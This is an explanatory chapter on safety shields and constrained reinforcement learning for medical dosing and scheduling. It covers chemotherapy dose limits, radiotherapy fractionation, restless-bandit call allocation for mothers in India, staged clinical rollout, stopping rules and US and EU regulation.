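Doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, can permanently weaken the heart. In 2003, Sandra Swain and colleagues estimated that 5% of patients develop heart failure by a total dose of 400 mg per square metre of body surface (mg/m²), 26% by 550 mg/m² and 48% by 700 mg/m². Doctors therefore limit the lifetime total, often to 450–550 mg/m².

To enforce a limit of 450 mg/m², the designer adds the remaining allowance b to the state. The shield allows a dose a only if a ≤ b, and the allowance then falls to b − a. At 60 mg/m² per cycle, a new patient can have seven full doses, which leaves 30, so the shield cuts an eighth dose to 30 or blocks it. A patient who has already had 240 at another hospital starts with 210, enough for three full doses. The shield needs only a comparison and a subtraction, not a model of the patient. It fails only if the records are wrong, such as when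 the other hospital's doses are missing.

A policy that takes the allowance as an input can plan around it, perhaps by saving some of the drug for a relapse. *Saute RL* notes that a single policy can learn to handle a range of allowances if each training episode starts with a random one. That would suit patients with different treatment histories.

The dose limit is only a proxy for a limit on heart damage. Swain and colleagues estimate that one patient in twenty has heart failure at 400 mg/m², a dose the shield would permit. To limit the damage itself, the shield would have to predict it for each patient.

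Some harm heals during treatment. White blood cells fall after a cycle and recover over the following weeks, so a patient can exceed a limit halfway through a course and still finish within it. To prevent this, the limit must hold at every step. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), McMahan and Zhu developed algorithms for such limits in 2024 by adding the running total of harm to the state, and showed that the problem can be computationally hard.

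If a limit applies per week or per cycle, the counter resets at the start of each period. Dialysis patients often receive darbepoetin, a drug that raises haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Too little haemoglobin causes fatigue, and aiming too high raises the risk of clots and strokes. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* compared haemoglobin targets in the records of 8,628 patients, under a protocol that capped the dose at 150 µg a week.

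This study compared fixed protocols, so it provides no evidence for learned schedules, but anaemia treatment illustrates a risk of learning from patient records. *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability* notes that randomised trials of high haemoglobin targets gave different results from observational studies of patients with similar levels. A policy that learned from observational records could therefore aim for a haemoglobin level that is harmful to pursue.

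### A total that must be reached

Radiotherapy also has a lower limit on dose, because the tumour must receive a prescribed total. Doctors divide this total into daily *fractions*, and the distance between the tumour and nearby organs changes from day to day. *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Adaptive Fractionation* (2011) gives larger fractions on days when the tumour is far from those organs. The state contains the day's anatomy and the dose still to deliver.

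Suppose 4 gray (Gy, a unit of radiation dose) remain, with two days left and a maximum of 3 Gy a day. A nearby organ receives 20% of the day's dose on a good day and 80% on a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Splitting the dose equally between the days gives the organ 2 Gy on average. If the first day's dose is instead 3 Gy when that day is good and 1 Gy when it is bad, with the rest given on the second day, the average falls to 1.7 Gy. A shield should block a first dose below 1 Gy, because the rest would exceed the second day's limit.

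In the paper's calculations, adaptive fractions reduced the organ's dose by 5 to 85%. The reduction depended on how much the anatomy moved, how many fractions there were and how much their size could vary.

### Learned cancer schedules

Reinforcement learning is less mature in cancer care than other kinds of machine learning, according to *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, and its clinical use depends on reliable simulators and safety-focused validation. Many reinforcement learning methods for scheduling treatment also penalize toxicity instead of setting a limit on it.

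*Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling* (Ghislain, Martin and colleagues, 2025) simulates a slice of tissue in which healthy and cancer cells grow, compete for oxygen and die. Once a day, the policy chooses a dose of 1, 2, 3 or 4 Gy based on the number of cells of each kind. The penalty for killing a healthy cell is five times the reward for killing a cancer cell, and there is a further penalty for the dose. The researchers calculated the risk of complications only afterwards, so training placed no limit on it. The table gives averages over 100 simulated treatments.

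| Tumour site | Conventional dose | Learned dose | Complications, conventional | Complications, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum | 51 Gy | 26 Gy | 10.7% | 0.006% |
| Head and neck | 59 Gy | 34 Gy | 80.4% | 31.3% |
| Lung | 57 Gy | 35 Gy | 99.4% | 61.9% |

Both schedules eradicated the tumour in at least 99% of simulations. But the simulator may be inaccurate, because conventional treatment inflamed almost every simulated patient's lungs, and doctors would be unlikely to keep using a treatment that did this. The learned policy gave 8 to 11 large fractions on average, while the conventional schedule gave 28 to 30 small ones. The study did not test a fixed schedule of few large fractions, so the benefit may come from the size of the fractions rather than from learning.

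The rectal policy failed when the tumour was more resistant to radiation than the one it was trained on. The share of cells that survive a dose D is roughly exp(−αD − βD²), where α and β measure sensitivity to radiation. A 4 Gy fraction leaves about 10% of the training tumour's cells alive, but 71% of the most resistant tumour's cells and 68% of healthy cells. The policy never eradicated this resistant tumour, and the risk of complications rose to 32%. It continued treatment for an average of 42 fractions and 63 Gy. A cap at the conventional 51 Gy would have stopped it sooner without requiring any information about the tumour. Retraining on the resistant tumour still produced no cures and raised the risk to 58%.

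In *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026) modelled a tumour as 21 groups of cells with different levels of drug resistance. They capped the dose at any one time but only penalised the total dose. For one typical patient, a calculated optimal schedule shrank the tumour by 87.7% and a learned policy shrank it by 89.1%. The calculated schedule minimises a combination of tumour size and drug use, so the greater shrinkage doesn't mean that the policy was better. Across 100 virtual patients whose tumour growth and drug sensitivity varied by up to 10%, the policy shrank tumours by an average of 84.1%. It relied on knowing the exact size of all 21 groups, which Kidane and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation.

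### Treating less to control the tumour longer

Killing as many cancer cells as possible can backfire, because resistant cells then have less competition. *Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug so that enough sensitive cells survive to hold the resistant ones back. Ma, Wang and colleagues simulated this approach in *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment* (2026), using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from seven men with prostate cancer. In the simulation, a doctor measures the tumour every 30 days and, if it is above a threshold, gives the drug for all or part of the next 30 days. The cancer counts as having progressed when the tumour is 20% larger than at the start.

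The table shows days until progression for four of the patients. In the "halving" schedule, treatment stops when the tumour has halved and restarts when it is back to its original size.

| Patient | Continuous drug | Halving | Threshold, all 30 days | Threshold, part of 30 days | Share of days on the drug, last schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,076 | 1,844 | 2,565 | 2,967 | 35% |
| 20 | 1,501 | 1,861 | 1,922 | 2,012 | 43% |
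| 78 | 1,252 | 1,454 | 1,468 | 1,491 | 36% |
| 12 | 924 | 976 | 980 | 980 | 72% |

Treating for only part of the 30 days produced a median gain of 23 days across all seven patients. The 402-day gain highlighted in the abstract is from patient 25. A learned policy with the same treatment window did about as well as the threshold rule, and could do better when it also chose the number of treatment days. A doctor can read and check the threshold rule, so the learned policy would need a clear advantage to justify replacing it.

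The best threshold for patient 25 was 99% of the tumour's original size. Just above the best threshold, treatment starts too late and the time to progression drops sharply, so a small error in the model could shorten that time by more than the schedule extends it. Ma and colleagues also tuned each schedule to the patient's fitted model, which a doctor would not have at the start of treatment.

Trials in patients have tested simpler versions. According to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*, intermittent hormone therapy on a fixed schedule made little or no difference to cancer outcomes. Ma and colleagues' model produced mostly similar results. Alternating 30 days on and 30 days off delayed progression by only 2 to 4% in five of the seven patients, but in patient 12 the cancer progressed on day 56, during the first break. An influential 2017 trial did adjust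 treatment to each patient's tumour, but it had only 11 patients.

### Sharing a fixed number of places

A clinic that can help only K patients a week has one limit shared by all its patients. Researchers model this as a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a name that comes from slot machines. Each patient is an "arm" with its own small MDP, and the clinic pulls an arm by helping that patient. The arms are restless because patients' states change even when nobody helps them.

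An exact solution is impractical for large numbers of patients, because the best choice for one depends on the states of all the others. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut. He relaxed the limit so that it has to hold only on average, and used a Lagrange multiplier λ, as in constrained training, to put a price on each place:

maximise E[ total reward − λ (places used − K) ]

For a fixed λ, the patients no longer affect one another, so the clinic can solve each patient's MDP separately. The *Whittle index* of a patient's current state is the value of λ at which helping and waiting are equally good. The clinic then enforces the strict limit by helping the K patients with the highest indices.

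In an invented example, three patients have stopped listening to weekly health messages, and a nurse can call one of them each week. The reward is 1 for every week that a patient listens, without discounting, and calling somebody who already listens has no effect. Let p be the chance that a patient listens next week without a call, q the chance with a call, and s the chance that a listener continues for another week. The index is

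W = (q − p) / (1 − (s − p))

The numerator is how much a call raises the chance of listening next week. Dividing by the denominator converts this into total extra weeks of listening.

| Patient | p | q | s | Whittle index (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 90% | 2.00 |
| B | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| C | 5% | 65% | 35% | 0.86 |

The nurse calls A. A call would raise C's chance of listening next week by 60 percentage points, more than for A or B, but C would soon stop listening again. If A starts listening, A's index drops to zero, and next week's call goes to C if C is still not listening. Calling only patients whose index exceeds a threshold between 0.86 and 2 weeks per call would also lead to exactly one call, but ranking the patients means the clinic doesn't have to find that threshold.

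The ranking is not always optimal, but under certain conditions it approaches the optimum as the numbers of patients and places grow. It always meets the capacity limit. Even if wrong probabilities lead the nurse to call the wrong patient, the nurse still makes only one call. A toxicity limit is only as reliable as the patient model, unless it limits the dose itself. A capacity limit does not ensure that patients like B ever get a call, so a clinic that wants to guarantee a maximum wait needs a separate rule.

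### Health calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care. Many mothers stop listening, and health workers can phone only some of them. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested whether the Whittle index could choose whom to call. They estimated the probabilities from 4,238 earlier participants, grouped into 40 clusters because there was too little data on each mother individually. A mother counted as engaged in a week if she listened to a message for more than 30 seconds.

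The researchers randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups for seven weeks. One group received no calls initiated by ARMMAN. The other two groups each received about 225 calls a week, one in order of enrolment (*round robin*) and the other by Whittle index. "Engagement drops" are the fall in the number of engaged mothers since the start, summed over all the weeks.

| Group | Engagement drops | Reduction |
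|---|---|---|
| No added calls | 1,944 | |
| Round robin | 1,843 | 5.2% |
| Whittle index | 1,322 | 32.0% |

Compared with no calls, the reduction was significant for the Whittle index (p = 0.044) but not for round robin (p = 0.74). The comparison between the two calling methods matters most because it isolates the choice of whom to call, and it was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.098). All of the Whittle group's first-week calls went to mothers who were not engaged, compared with 64% of the round-robin group's. A simple rule of calling mothers who had stopped listening might have achieved part of the benefit, but the trial did not test this.

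Later field studies used newer data to estimate the probabilities. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes two from 2022, each using a model trained on data from the previous study. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial with three groups of 3,000 mothers. Two of the groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. For one group, the researchers predicted the probabilities as accurately as they could and then ranked the mothers, which reduced engagement drops by 10% compared with no calls. For the other, they used *decision-focused learning*, which trains the predictions to produce good choices of whom to call, and this reduced them by 31%. The first method had much less effect than a similar one in 2021, even though there were enough calls for up to 60% of the mothers instead of about 20%. The benefit may therefore vary considerably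 between groups of mothers and versions of the model.

The system went into regular use in April 2022 and had served more than 350,000 mothers by 2024. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the calls changed health behaviour. The study enrolled 34,453 mothers in three cohorts and later surveyed about 1,550 of them with 23 questions. In the first two cohorts, 30.6% of the mothers who received a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of similar mothers who did not receive one (p = 0.041). The figures for iron were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098), a difference the paper also describes as significant. The third cohort showed no significant difference.

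The strongest result, on the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008), is hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign of better knowledge, but they scored only "2.5" and "more than 2.5" as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight would have been marked wrong. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew the weight. With 23 questions, about one result below 0.05 is likely by chance alone. The survey also included only the treated mothers who had answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those selected, while the comparison group had no such filter. Mothers who answer their phones may be more likely to take their supplements.

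## Putting a shielded policy into clinical use

A hospital should hand over control to a dosing policy in steps, taking each step only when the one before has produced the right evidence, because a bad insulin dose can put someone in a coma. ARMMAN could try its calling system on thousands of mothers at once because a bad choice wasted little more than a phone call.

### From simulation to automatic doses

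Testing starts in simulation, on patients unlike those in training, because policies trained under a safety limit have proved less safe on unseen patients. The developer freezes the policy and the shield, then tries insulin sensitivities, absorption rates and eating habits outside the training range. The tests also need to include faults, such as a sensor that drops out for an hour or a dose that the pump reports but never delivers. The system should meet its limit in every patient group, because an overall average can hide a group that exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL. If adults spend 2% of the time below that level and children 8%, a population that is one-sixth children averages 3% and passes, although the children are at twice the limit.

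The next stage is *silent running*, in which the policy receives live patient data, but nobody sees its doses and the pump doesn't deliver them. Clinicians treat patients as usual while the software records every proposed dose, shield decision and forecast. The hospital learns whether the data arrive complete, how often the shield would intervene, and how accurate the forecasts are for the doses that clinicians gave. If the shield's design assumes that forecasts are more than 10 mg/dL too high in at most 5% of two-hour windows, the hospital can test that assumption in each patient group.

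During silent running, the effects of the policy's own doses can only be estimated through off-policy evaluation. Silent running can also hide insulin stacking. If the policy proposes 3 units and the nurse gives 1, the next proposal is for a patient who has had 1 unit, so a dangerous series of doses never builds up. Before moving on, the team should replay the proposals in a simulator from the recorded states, and experts should review the cases where the policy and the clinicians disagreed most.

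In the third step, clinicians see the advice and decide whether to follow it. The Shanghai trial of RL-DITR worked this way, with physicians rejecting about one recommendation in ten. The hospital needs to compare the system with ordinary care in a randomised trial and find out what the rejected doses would have done. Suppose a system makes seven recommendations a day, clinicians reject a tenth of them, and one in fifty of the rejected doses would have caused a severe low. Automatic dosing would then cause 14 severe lows per 1,000 patient-days, even though the trial recorded none. An expert panel should examine every rejection, and the designer should add the valid reasons for rejection to the shield. Automatic dosing should wait until clinicians stop finding serious errors in the recommendations.

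The first automatic actions should be those whose mistakes are easiest to correct, such as briefly pausing insulin. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin at set thresholds. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared a Medtronic algorithm for predicted low glucose, software that has no screen of its own and relies on the pump or a phone app for alerts. Once automatic pauses have proved safe, the hospital can allow small automatic doses under a fixed cap, at first only while staff are nearby and only for patients like those in the earlier steps. Relaxing one restriction at a time makes it easier to find the cause if harm increases.

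### What event-free days can prove

Suppose the hospital wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that severe events occur less than once per 1,000 patient-days. The zero-event bound requires about 3,000 patient-days without a severe event, such as 100 patients for 30 days each. One event raises the requirement to about 4,750 days, and two raise it to about 6,300. A good system can also fail the test through bad luck. One with a true rate of one event per 10,000 days has a 26% chance of at least one event in 3,000 days.

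Whether one severe event per 1,000 days is acceptable depends on the length of treatment. At that rate, one patient in 200 would have an event during a five-day hospital stay, while someone who wears a pump all year would have one about every three years. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 years of use would take about 110,000 event-free days, or 300 people using the pump for a year.

In Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues' trial of a closed-loop insulin pump, none of the 112 people who used the pump for six months had severe low blood sugar, but one had ketoacidosis. With no severe lows in roughly 20,000 patient-days, the rate of severe lows is below about one per 19 years of use, at 95% confidence.

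These calculations assume that days are independent, but days from the same patient resemble one another. Suppose the policy causes severe events on 5% of days in the 2% of patients who are most sensitive, and never in anyone else. The average rate is exactly one event per 1,000 patient-days, so the system should pass the test only 5% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for three ways of collecting 3,000 days.

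| Patients | Days each | Chance of no severe event |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% |
| 10 | 300 | 82% |

A safety claim should give the number of patients as well as the number of days. If 100 patients each complete a month without an event, as many as 3% of all patients could still have one within a month.

The calculations also assume that conditions stay the same. Days from a summer trial don't cover winter infections, which make insulin less effective. Days when clinicians could refuse a dose can't support a claim about automatic dosing, and days before a software update count only if the update didn't change the risk.

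### Signs to monitor

Once the system is in use, the hospital should compare its behavior with the baseline from silent running and the trials. Most warning signs have more than one explanation.

| Sign | Possible explanations | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The shield intervenes more often | Patients or sensors have changed, or a new policy proposes riskier doses | Dates of sensor and software changes |
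| The shield intervenes less often | The policy has improved, or the sensors read too high | Sensor readings against blood tests |
| Forecasts are too high in one patient group | The shield's model doesn't fit that group | Rate of lows after permitted doses |
| The backup policy runs for longer | Data are missing, or the shield finds no safe dose | The reason for each switch |
| Clinicians override more doses | The advice has got worse, or staff distrust it | Their written reasons |
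| Clinicians almost never override | The advice is good, or staff have stopped checking it | A simulated case with bad advice |
| More sensor data are missing | Sensors are failing, or the connection is poor | Glucose just before each gap |

The hospital should measure both the size and the direction of forecast errors. A forecast that is 15 mg/dL too high can lead the shield to allow a dangerous dose, while one that is 15 mg/dL too low makes the shield cautious, and the two errors cancel in a simple average. The hospital should also check forecasts separately for the doses the shield allowed, since a shield tends to allow doses whose forecasts are too optimistic.

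The time patients spend under the backup policy affects how well a trial measures the learned policy. If the learned policy runs for only half the day, the backup provides half the patient's treatment. Marketed insulin pumps already have such a backup. According to an FDA summary republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the Omnipod 5 pump switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and while a new sensor warms up. In this mode, it gives no more than the patient's preprogrammed background insulin. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives.

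Missing readings can also make the outcomes look better than they are. If the sensor covers 80% of the day and 1% of its readings are low, the patient may have spent anything from 0.8% to 20.8% of the day low.

### A stopping rule

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end automatic dosing, so that staff don't have to negotiate the threshold after someone has come to harm. Suppose a hospital accepts 0.5 severe events per 1,000 patient-days but not 2. After k events in t thousand patient-days, the ratio

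R = 4ᵏ e^(−1.5t)

is how many times more likely the results are under the higher rate than under the lower one. The team stops when R reaches 20. If events are independent and the true rate is 0.5 or less, the chance of ever stopping by mistake is at most 5%, no matter how often the team checks.

| Severe event | Stop if it happens within |
|---|---|
| Third | 775 patient-days |
| Fourth | 1,699 patient-days |
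| Fifth | 2,623 patient-days |

This rule is slow. If the true rate is 2 per 1,000, it takes more than 2,300 patient-days on average to trigger a stop, and by then about five people will have had a severe event. The hospital therefore needs faster triggers too. Forecast errors are much more frequent than severe lows, so they provide evidence sooner. If a shield's margin is expected to fail in 5% of windows, the chance of 12 or more failures in 100 independent windows is under 1%, so seeing that many is reason enough to pause.

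Some events should stop the system the first time they happen. If the shield lets through a dose that its rules forbid, the software is faulty, whether or not the patient is harmed. An episode of severe low blood sugar should return that patient to ordinary treatment while the team reviews the logs.

Stopping the system has to mean switching to a treatment that clinicians have already tested, not ending all insulin. People who don't benefit from the system's success should have the authority to stop it and to decide when the cause of the stop is clear enough to restart it.

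### Updates

A sound shield's guarantee still holds after the policy is retrained, because it doesn't depend on the policy's reward. But the new policy may treat patients less effectively or make the shield intervene more often, so its effectiveness needs to be tested again.

This independence applies only to shields that strictly enforce a limit. The forecasting shield in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* only makes risky doses less likely. If retraining raises the policy's probability of giving a risky dose from 99% to 99.9%, the probability with the shield at its smallest penalty rises from 40% to 87%. The protection from a shield that checks each action's risk separately also depends on the policy, because the policy determines how often the patient runs that risk. A shield margin that the designer set using errors under the old policy needs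 recalibration.

A change of patients or sensors can invalidate even a strict shield. If a new sensor reads 10 mg/dL higher than the old one, a shield that requires a forecast of at least 80 mg/dL may allow a dose that takes the patient to 70, which uses up the shield's whole margin. A shield built from adults' data has no established guarantee for children. After either change, the hospital should return to silent running.

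The designer can also change the shield itself. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields whose risk threshold is relaxed as the policy improves. In a clinic, that would change how much harm the system permits, so whoever set the original limit should have to approve the change.

### Clinicians and alarms

Clinicians often ignore computer advice. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit can carry over to alerts that matter.

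Frequent false alarms make this worse, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted alarms in five intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, and of the 12,671 heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. A high share of false alarms is almost unavoidable when the event is rare. If readings are taken every five minutes and 1% of them set off a false alarm, each patient has about three false alarms a day. With one severe event per 1,000 patient-days, only about one alarm in 2,900 would be for a severe event, even if none were missed. The shield should therefore record routine interventions silently and sound an alarm only when somebody has to act.

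Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on the system. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 45% correctly. Reading a mammogram differs from choosing a dose, but the result is a reason not to treat a clinician's approval as an independent check.

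Doctors can't reliably report whether a policy's advice influenced them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no relation between how useful doctors said the AI's explanations were and whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. A hospital can get better evidence by having clinicians write down a dose before they see the advice, at least for a sample of cases.

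Automatic pumps also dose too often for staff to confirm each dose. Thirty pumps on one ward make 8,640 dosing decisions a day. Staff can still watch trends and respond to failures.

### Rules in the United States

US law does not require a mathematical proof of safety for automated insulin dosing. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the requirements for software that calculates doses and commands a separate pump. The FDA created this device class in December 2019, at the request of the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care, for its Control-IQ system. Manufacturers can bring later controllers to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an authorised one and meet the special requirements of the class.

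The manufacturer must provide clinical data from the intended patients and a study showing that users can operate the device safely. It must also show that treatment stays safe when devices lose contact and that the controller can handle data outside the expected range. The controller must log its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. It may take readings only from glucose sensors that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts another type. The label must warn against using the controller in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them. The FDA can also require data collection after launch to look for rare harm.

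The closest thing to a formal guarantee is a *traceability analysis*, which must show that the design adequately controls every hazard and that the manufacturer has validated each control. A proof about a shield could support that analysis but would not replace the clinical data. MobiHealthNews reported that when the FDA authorised the first controller, it warned that wrong calculations, wrong commands and delayed insulin could still occur.

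In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump with Control-IQ. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down, stopping insulin delivery. The FDA's recall notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths as of mid-April that year. A shield that checks only the size of doses would not have prevented this, because the fault was outside the dosing calculation.

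The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan for future updates that the agency reviews together with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each.

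The December 2024 edition recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. It allows for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. A plan might therefore let the manufacturer retrain the policy while the shield stays fixed. If the manufacturer departs from the agreed method, it will probably need a new submission. A change not listed in the plan, such as support for a new sensor, needs its own assessment under the ordinary rules.

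### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as automated insulin dosing does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. It also defines safety components to include any part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, which fits a shield well.

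*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's duties as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They do not include a formal guarantee.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge can override the system and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust the system's output too much. On an insulin pump, a stop button should switch the pump to background insulin, as the Omnipod 5 does when it stops receiving sensor readings, because ending all delivery would not be safe for long.

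The 2026 amendment exempts systems already on the market before August 2028 from these duties until their design changes significantly. For a learned policy, the exemption may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect public hospitals.

Medical devices must also meet the EU's separate device rules. To reduce duplication, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent device rules can limit duties under the Act. Guidance on monitoring devices after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), describes a further Commission proposal from December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.
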